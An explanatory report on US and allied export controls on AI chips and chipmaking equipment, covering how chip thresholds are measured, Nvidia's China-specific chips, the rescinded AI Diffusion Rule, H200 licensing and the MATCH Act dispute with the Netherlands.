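# National security barriers around AI: how they work and whether they make AI safer

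## What is a national security barrier around AI, and what is it for?

A national security barrier around artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of measures a state uses to keep AI technology from its rivals, protect its own supplies of it and build the capability to make it at home. The United States introduced the central part of its barrier in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. In 2026 Washington began to treat some AI models in a similar way. China has responded by restricting minerals that American industry needs, and both governments now fund domestic production of things their companies used to import.

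American officials have defended these measures mainly on military grounds, arguing that advanced computing improves weapons, surveillance and cyber operations, so a rival should have less of it. A separate argument concerns the dangers of AI itself. Some people think holding a rival back gives the leading developers time to make their systems safe, while others think the contest makes everyone hurry. The military and safety arguments need different evidence, but public debate about chips and China often mixes them up.

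### From chip design to a working model

Most of the barrier consists of rules about particular steps in the long industrial process that produces an AI model. The process begins with the design of an AI chip, a processor for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, whose H100 is a well-known AI chip, leads the field; AMD, Google and Amazon are the other large American designers. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, for which they rely heavily on two companies, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo, a research outlet on China's economy, lists that software among the industry's choke points, where there are so few suppliers that a government with power over them can cut off a buyer.

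A factory then prints the circuits onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Chipmakers name each generation of their process by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. Below about 7 nanometres, printing requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. MacroPolo estimates that one machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML reported selling 535 machines of all types in 2025. A rival would have trouble copying the company because much of the skill lies with its suppliers, of which it reported 5,100 that year.

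Few factories can use such machines well. TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it and feed it data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

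Memory shows how a state can use a choke point, and also how a buyer can prepare for it. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the institute estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth some $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American controls then all but closed the Chinese market. The suppliers hardly suffered, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the HBM in the world in the second half of 2025. A ban is easier to keep when the seller has other customers waiting. (The same four companies used only about 12% of advanced processor output in 2025, because phones and ordinary computers need those factories too.)

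Most of the firms at these choke points are not American, but Washington has power over them because their products depend on American technology. This gives it power over China, which cannot easily buy elsewhere. A legal commentary on the October 2022 rules, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, describes both conditions: every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States, and China lacks domestic substitutes of equal quality. The second condition does not hold in ordinary packaging and testing, the last steps for most chips. MacroPolo puts Chinese firms' share of that market at 25% and American firms' share at 20%, so a ban there would achieve little.

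Finished chips go into data centres, warehouses that hold thousands of them with the power and cooling to run them. Developers need this computing power, usually called compute, to train and run models. It is very unevenly spread. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what they can use, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling nearly closes the gap.

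Training turns compute into a model. A developer runs a large body of text and other data through the chips, often for weeks, and the process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over a network.

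Control is harder at this end of the process because a file of model weights fits on a few disks, and nobody can recall it after publication. An EUV machine, by comparison, fills a factory hall, and only one company sells it. People can also use chips over a network from another country. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, get almost all their compute from cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour. Developers in other countries can rent chips the same way without any chip crossing a border, which is called remote access.

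### The three parts of a barrier

The best-known part of a barrier is denying technology to rivals, mainly through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. A government can also stop a rival's companies from buying a domestic firm for its know-how, and stop its own investors from financing the rival's industry.

Securing supply is a defensive measure, since a country that imports chips or minerals can be cut off from them. In an April 2023 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, President Biden's then national security adviser said that the United States made only about 10% of the world's semiconductors and that China processed more than 80% of critical minerals, the metals and other materials needed for electronics, batteries and weapons. Stockpiles and suppliers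 in friendly countries help reduce this risk.

The remaining part is building capability at home. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. Sullivan presented this as insurance and said the aim was "not autarky", meaning the country did not intend to make everything itself. He also counted people as capability. In an earlier speech from September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, he listed easier immigration for scientists and engineers as one pillar of the strategy, alongside investment, alliances and technology protection.

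Analysts often summarise the scheme as "promote" and "protect". *Emily Weinstein's Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* argues that a country cannot compete without doing both in tandem. In practice, the two interfere with each other as often as they help. The CHIPS Act combines them by barring companies that take its money from using it to expand in China in ways that harm American security. But American chip companies spend much of their revenue from China on research, so banning sales there reduces funding for the research that the building programme is meant to strengthen. Rivals can also retaliate. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and magnets containing them, which created a supply problem for the United States that its own denial policy had helped cause.

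### How trade policy became security policy

The US government's slogan for the barrier predates the contest over AI and comes from a plan to control fewer things. In April 2010 the Obama administration reviewed an export control system dating from the Cold War. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative* criticised the system for having two separate control lists, three licensing agencies that could not see each other's licences, and almost 130,000 licences in a single year. The administration thought this volume of licensing weakened protection of the few things that mattered, and its remedy was "to build high walls around a smaller yard". Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made the same case by quoting Frederick the Great's maxim that "he who defends everything defends nothing" (Aftergood, 2010, *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform*).

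The United States applied a fairly relaxed version of this idea to China. Officials tried to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones, and they allowed most commercial trade as long as they were confident that American technology stayed one or two generations ahead. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has described this lead as the original meaning of "small yard, high fence". She says the approach was starting to break down by the mid-2010s because China had become a major technological power.

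US policy on technology and China changed in 2018, though the dispute over tariffs drew more attention. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Fortune (2022) that President Trump's tariffs were large in dollars but hardly affected the balance of trade and had no strategic design. Other measures that year did have a strategic purpose. Trump signed a law that widened the government's power to review Chinese investment in young technology companies, and his officials considered keeping Chinese equipment out of American 5G networks. The Commerce Department also invited public comments on controls over emerging technologies. Brookings' *Protecting Sensitive Technologies Without Constricting Their Development* describes that little-noticed consultation as potentially more consequential than the trade talks between Trump and Xi Jinping.

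In *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, an essay in the magazine Majalla, policy researchers Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks brought the old slogan "small yard, high fence", which they credited to Gates, into this new argument. They urged the government to choose a few technologies and guard them aggressively. They opposed a general separation of the American and Chinese economies. American companies, they wrote, needed Chinese customers, researchers and partners to stay ahead, and a crude barrier would hurt the United States.

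The Biden administration kept the slogan but changed the aim. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that controls can impose costs on an adversary and could, over time, weaken its forces.

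Under the older policy, American companies could sell China chips two generations behind the best, so China could buy better chips each year as the best improved. Under the new policy, the permitted level need not rise. The October 2022 controls followed within a month. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* calls them the most expansive export control action in decades and says they were intended "to dramatically slow, if not freeze" Chinese development. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) contrasts them with an earlier policy that had mainly blocked items likely to have military use, or transfers that would cause the US to lose its advantage.

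A few days after the controls came out, Sullivan was describing them as "small yard, high fence", the NZ Herald reported. In April 2023 he promised that the restrictions would be "carefully tailored" and would cover a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries that challenged the United States militarily. He denied that they were a "technology blockade", as Beijing called them, and said ordinary trade would continue. Trade between the two countries had set a record the year before.

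One policy probably could not both keep the promise and achieve the new aim. A commentary that CNAS (2024) published in the last weeks of the Biden administration argued that the strategy pursued two goals "inherently in conflict", a fundamental shift in the geopolitics of technology and an undisturbed world economy, and was falling short of both. The goals conflict because a list of militarily useful items can stay short, but a policy that seeks the largest possible lead has no reason to stop adding items. Almost any machine, material or component might help the other side catch up. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), Paul Triolo gives an example from the first set of rules, which drew the line for advanced processors at 16 and 14 nanometres when the leading factories were already at 7 and 5. Triolo advises companies on China for a consultancy and is a firm critic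 of the controls, but the gap is a matter of record. Sullivan's trade figures do not rebut his criticism, since total trade can grow while the controls cover nearly all of one industry.

### Four tests

People who ask whether the barrier works may be asking whether it denies the rival the restricted technology, whether it delays or weakens the rival's AI, what it costs, or whether it makes AI safer. A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another.

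Denial is the easiest to check, because people can try to count chips. Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time to 5%. This is evidence of denial, though smuggled chips and foreign data centres may give China more compute than that. It is weak evidence of delay, because a developer with fewer chips may find methods that need fewer, or buy from a domestic maker. Chinese chips have already filled part of the gap left by American ones. By Epoch AI's count, the Chinese technology company Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China in the year to April 2026, at least by the chips' rated speed.

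Judging whether the controls have delayed China also requires estimating how much progress it would have made with free access to American chips. Triolo asks what the controls have slowed, when Chinese laboratories keep releasing better models. A supporter can reply that those models would have been better still without the controls. The new releases are consistent with both positions, so deciding between them requires that estimate.

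The most obvious cost of the controls is lost sales for American and allied companies. Triolo quotes a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the controls impose significant costs on the firms whose technology they protect. The costs also include China's licences for rare earths and any boost the controls gave to Chinese manufacturers. Triolo complains that nobody in government weighed costs against benefits before October 2022. A government might reasonably accept high costs for a real military advantage, but it would need to know that it was getting one.

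Whether a barrier makes AI safer depends on the danger. If the danger is a hostile army with better AI, delay is nearly the same as safety, at least for the country that imposes it. Sullivan made this case when he spoke of technology that could "tilt the military balance". If the danger is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct, how careful the developer is matters more than its nationality. Even a barrier that denied and delayed perfectly could then do harm if the rival skipped safety tests to catch up, or if the leader used its extra time to build faster.

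The reverse can also happen. If a government makes a laboratory protect its model weights from foreign spies, and Chinese developers train an equally good model six months later, the rule has delayed them very little. But it may still have kept the model from a criminal group that could never have trained one, and that group might have been the greater danger.

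## How do the controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines work?

The American controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president regulate what leaves the country and, in many cases, what foreign companies do with American technology afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules. It can bring a rule into force almost at once and take comments later, as it did in October 2022. When companies complained about the haste, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

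### From the control list to a licence

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, each with a short code. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Each entry sets technical limits, and sending a chip above those limits to certain countries requires a licence. Weaker chips come under less strict entries. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's table of the first rules, lists an entry for processors that perform 8 trillion operations a second or more, which a recent phone can do. Exporters can usually ship such chips without a licence, unless they know that the chips are going into something like a Chinese supercomputer.

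The 2022 chip rule covered only China, but a year later BIS extended it to other states under American arms embargoes and to some other countries that are not close allies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 40 countries before the latest additions. Sellers also need a licence to supply any firm that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm takes delivery.

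Exporters can still sell a controlled item if they get a licence, and their chances depend on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason to agree. Under a presumption of approval, they normally grant the licence, and under case-by-case review they start with no default answer. Under the October 2023 rule, an application to export H100s to a Saudi company had a presumption of approval, while an application to export them to a Shanghai company or its Saudi branch had a presumption of denial. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled items.

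The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that BIS considers a threat. Sellers need a licence to send them even ordinary goods that others can buy freely. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Because the list works by name, a company can avoid it by setting up a subsidiary under a new name. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but Trump agreed to suspend that extension for a year, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The chip rules avoid part of this problem because they depend on where a buyer's parent company is based.

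### A chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss many sales. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology.

Suppose a distributor in Taipei wants to send an H100 to a company in Shenzhen. BIS has jurisdiction over the sale if three things are true. The chip must be powerful enough to meet the limits in the control list, and the H100 is. It must derive from American technology, either directly or because the factory relies on major equipment that does. The H100 meets this condition because TSMC makes it with American machines and Nvidia's engineers use American design software. Finally, the chip must be going to a country or company that the rule covers, as China is. The distributor therefore needs a licence from Washington,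 even though both companies are in Asia.

American officials cannot stop shipments inside Taiwan, so they enforce the rule by fining the companies involved or putting them on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American tools, software and parts. TSMC could hardly run its factories without these. The rule therefore works as long as foreign manufacturers need American suppliers more than they need Chinese customers.

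Trump first used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020. That version depended on who the buyer was, so it covered Huawei's chips whatever their performance, and TSMC stopped taking the company's orders. The version that depends on chip performance dates from October 2022.

A chip designer that a factory knows little about may also be ordering for someone on the Entity List. A January 2025 rule revised the 3A090 entry to address this (Federal Register, 2025). Manufacturers must now presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless BIS trusts the designer or the chip is demonstrably too simple. BIS tightened the requirement again in November 2026. Designers based in Israel can no longer qualify automatically and need individual approval (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

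### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needed a number that would separate AI chips from ordinary ones. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula begins with a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Including it stops a manufacturer from changing the score by choosing which precision to quote. For example, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same TPP at either precision.

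Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800.

TPP on its own would leave an easy way round the rule, since a buyer could order many small chips and connect them. In 2023 BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

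The applicable area covers only the silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of it, so its performance density is about 19.4.

Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the stricter of two classes if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The lower class covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Exporting chips in either class to China requires a licence, but an exception lets some sales go ahead without one if the exporter notifies BIS first and BIS does not object.

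The H100 is more than three times over the limit for the stricter class. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the rule came out. It does about 74 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 falls outside both classes, so it needed no licence in 2023.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
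|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20's density was low because it used as much silicon as an H100 but had only about 15% of the computing power. A chip with the H20's TPP and the H100's efficiency would need only about 120 square millimetres, but its density would be far above the limit, so Nvidia had to use a full-sized piece of silicon to sell a weak chip in China.

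### Chips built to fit the rules

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set a performance limit of 4,800, a little below Nvidia's A100, then a common chip for training models. The rule covered a chip only if it reached that limit and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS reasoned that training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so fast links mattered as much as processing speed.

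To pass BIS's test of link speed, Nvidia made the H800, which had the H100's full computing power but slower links of 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies could buy it without a licence for about a year. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which ended sales of the H800 and led Nvidia to make the H20.

In this revision BIS also responded to 43 public comments. One commenter thought that only a small group of experts could understand the first rule, and that cautious companies would refuse legitimate sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American companies left. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the calculation anyway, and it said it shared the second concern. Neither problem has an obvious fix. Adding criteria makes the rule harder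 to design around but also harder to follow.

In its next round of controls, in December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with a limit low enough to cover every type then in production. As a result, even Chinese designers that had found a factory to make their processors had trouble buying the memory they needed. BIS also restricted 24 more kinds of chipmaking equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List.

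HBM was also why the H20 stopped being exempt. A running model produces its answer a small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each piece, so it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. TPP doesn't account for this, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. The H20 could therefore be quite good at running models with a seventh of the H100's TPP, though it was much worse at training them.

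In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip with similar memory or link speeds. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way without publishing a rule. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

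Neither the limits nor the H20 had changed during those four months. An exporter could know the chip's exact total processing performance (TPP) and still not know whether it could sell the chip.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until the end of 2024, the rules targeted China and countries through which goods might reach China. In its last week, the Biden administration introduced the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said was meant to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips around the world. Under the rule, exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere and, for the first time, to export some model weights.

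Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Nineteen low-risk destinations could buy chips more or less freely, and 25 embargoed ones, most importantly China, could buy practically none. (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) counts 18 countries in the top tier, probably because it leaves out the United States.) Every other country could buy up to a limit. The basic limit was 790 million TPP per country in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators could get more by meeting security conditions and applying for a special status.

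Supporters of the middle tier argued that chips sold to a friendly country can be resold or rented to a Chinese company, and that because nobody can watch every buyer, capping total sales limits how many chips can leak this way. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule. Opponents thought it would lose the US too much goodwill. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Microsoft president Brad Smith, who said the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not count on America for AI. The European Commission objected that some member states were in the middle tier. Nvidia and AMD argued that some of the restricted countries would buy from China instead. That would require Chinese companies to have good chips to spare for export, and in early 2025 they were short of chips at home.

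Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Finding a replacement then took 18 months. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted one that sorted buyers by the size of their installations. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval, larger buyers would accept American inspectors on site, and anyone installing 200,000 or more would have to invest in data centres in the United States. The department withdrew the draft within weeks.

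The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, without effect, until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rule that replaced it sets licence requirements for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS is therefore regulating chips abroad again, but it has dropped the general quota and now puts most of the burden on sellers who supply those data centres.

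### Opening the door to the H200

China's own access changed more. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security formalized the decision in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

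The rule changed how officials review licence applications but left the control list as it was. An H200 still needs a licence, since its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. BIS now considers exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips above either ceiling still face a presumption of denial. The memory ceiling closes the gap that the H20 had exposed. BIS seems to have set the ceilings with existing products in mind. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X, at roughly 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second, only just fits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the ceilings.

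An applicant has to meet several conditions, most of which protect American buyers or check the chips and customers:

- The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The total TPP of a given product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States, counted from the day it first went on sale there.
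- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment on American soil and confirm the specifications.
- The buyer must not be a military user, must screen its own customers, and must disclose anyone in China and six other countries who will use the chips over a network.

The volume cap limits a chip's sales to China to half of its US sales, so Nvidia cannot use this route for a chip made only for China, as the H800 and the H20 were, unless it also sells the chip at home. The cap counts cumulative sales, so a chip that American companies have bought for two years starts with a large allowance.

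Compliance with the last condition is harder to judge, because a US laboratory that can confirm what a chip is can't confirm what a company in Hangzhou later does with it. The applicant sends BIS a description of the buyer's screening procedures, and BIS may check the certificates by any method it chooses.

The 25 per cent charge that Trump announced with the sale is separate from the rule. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains that it is a tariff on eligible chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to go to the United States for testing, and the easier review applies only to exports from there. The government probably taxes the chips on the way in because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption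 of denial.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. The H200's quality is an argument against selling it. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that the chip has abilities Chinese chips cannot yet match, which makes it useful for training.

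Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China for most of the year. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American officials had approved ten buyers, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By those figures, Washington had approved up to about a million chips, but Beijing was unwilling to let them in.

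CNA, citing two unnamed people, reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had roughly 10,000 H200s each and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. Nvidia told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. It also said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the H200's share of the $2.4 billion is unknown.

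These numbers are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips that quarter, the $2.4 billion would work out to $4,000 each, but an eight-chip H200 server sold in China for around $300,000 the year before. Even at $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would cover fewer than 100,000. Most of the Hong Kong stock may have been unsold or sold in another quarter, or the sources may have had the number wrong. The safest reading is that tens of thousands of chips had entered the mainland through approved channels by November, and that an unknown number, possibly several hundred thousand, had got as far as Hong Kong.

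Chinese companies kept buying weaker chips in large numbers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. The total list price was more than $35 billion. The American limits apply to each chip and do not restrict how many permitted chips a company can buy.

### Why the machines need the Netherlands and Japan

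A country with the right machines can make its own chips, so the United States also controls chipmaking equipment. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the tools that deposit and etch material on a wafer. In October 2022 BIS barred exports to Chinese factories that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or the more advanced types of two common kinds of memory. It also stopped American citizens and residents from helping those factories without a licence, and some American engineers in China had to leave their jobs.

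The printing machines come from outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, called immersion machines, pass it through a layer of water to print finer lines. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make immersion machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with American companies in several other steps. An American ban on its own would have sent Chinese customers to European and Japanese suppliers.

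During Trump's first term, the United States needed Dutch help to stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine that a Chinese customer had ordered. American rules then covered a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than a certain share of its value, and this machine fell below that share. Amuse on X recounts that the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, instead went to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, in 2019 according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

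Chinese factories turned to DUV machines, which their engineers can use to print lines closer together than the manufacturers intended. A machine that cannot print lines close enough together in one exposure can print half of them, shift slightly and print the rest. The extra exposures take longer and cost more, and they spoil more chips because each one has to line up with the one before. But the method works well enough for Huawei to produce its Ascend AI chips. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are thought to be running in China.

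The Biden administration persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. In September 2024 the Dutch extended their controls to two older immersion lithography models, and ASML then told shareholders that it would apply for those export licences to The Hague instead of Washington. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had their own controls.

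Dutch and Japanese rules have never quite matched the American ones. Broadly, all three countries restrict particular kinds of machine, but the United States also restricts sales to particular factories and stops its own companies from servicing equipment there. A Chinese factory that Applied Materials is barred from supplying can therefore still buy some machines from ASML and have ASML's engineers maintain them.

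Maintenance matters because these machines need constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes Chinese memory makers that have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would have little effect on them for some time. But without ASML's servicing, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would probably fall within 12 to 18 months, according to the same article.

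### The MATCH Act and the allies' objections

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) on 2 April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries a fixed period to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. The Senate version allows 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, and the House version allows 240 days. If an ally has not complied by then, BIS would use the foreign direct product rule to impose the restrictions itself on any machine that contains American technology.

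The president can already do most of this. Amuse on X, which wants Congress to drop the bill, argues that the bill would show foreign governments in advance which offers Trump may legally accept. Supporters see the fixed timetable as the bill's main benefit, because administrations have spent years negotiating while China bought machines. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use the machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market.

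The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Its main complaint is about sovereignty, since Washington would decide whether a Dutch company may sell a Dutch machine. The Dutch also think the bill would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue from China in 2025 and expects about 20% this year. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15%, or about €4.7 billion based on last year's revenue. ASML is usually said to earn only $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing in China, so he was presumably counting lost machine sales too.

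The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reports his claim that European controls have no leaks. In private, he urged ministers to keep their voices down for fear of provoking Washington, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The summary also says the White House responded to European complaints by saying that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. Japanese officials and companies were also worried, but they left their meetings in Congress thinking that the bill's sponsors might make concessions.

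European critics also point out that Nvidia was selling AI chips to China while Congress proposed to stop ASML from repairing machines there. This complaint has lost some of its force because the AI Overwatch Act, which is moving through Congress together with the MATCH Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. But the act would leave the H200 under the case-by-case review, so some difference in treatment would remain.

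The effect of a servicing ban is harder to predict. Critics of the bill say that Chinese engineers, cut off from ASML, would take apart the scanners they have and learn to maintain and copy them. If that took them a year or two, the ban would achieve little and cost ASML a large market. But the machines depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, and reproducing the spare parts may be nearly as hard as building a new machine. Nobody outside the Chinese factories knows how much their engineers can already do without help. Beijing has also threatened heavy penalties this year for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so if the bill passes, ASML may have to break either American or Chinese rules.

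*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in December 2026 the last congressional leader whose agreement was needed approved adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips after export, were added with it. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The negotiators conceded that ASML and its competitors could maintain restricted machines in China with American permission, which the earlier text had forbidden outright. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

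## How do Chinese developers still get restricted computing power?

Chinese developers have three main ways to get more computing power than domestic chips provide. They can buy American chips that the US government still permits, buy banned chips smuggled into China, or rent time on chips in another country. Nvidia reports licensed sales to its investors, and companies that rent out chips advertise for customers, so outsiders can learn something about both. Smugglers leave few records, so estimates of how many chips they move are rough.

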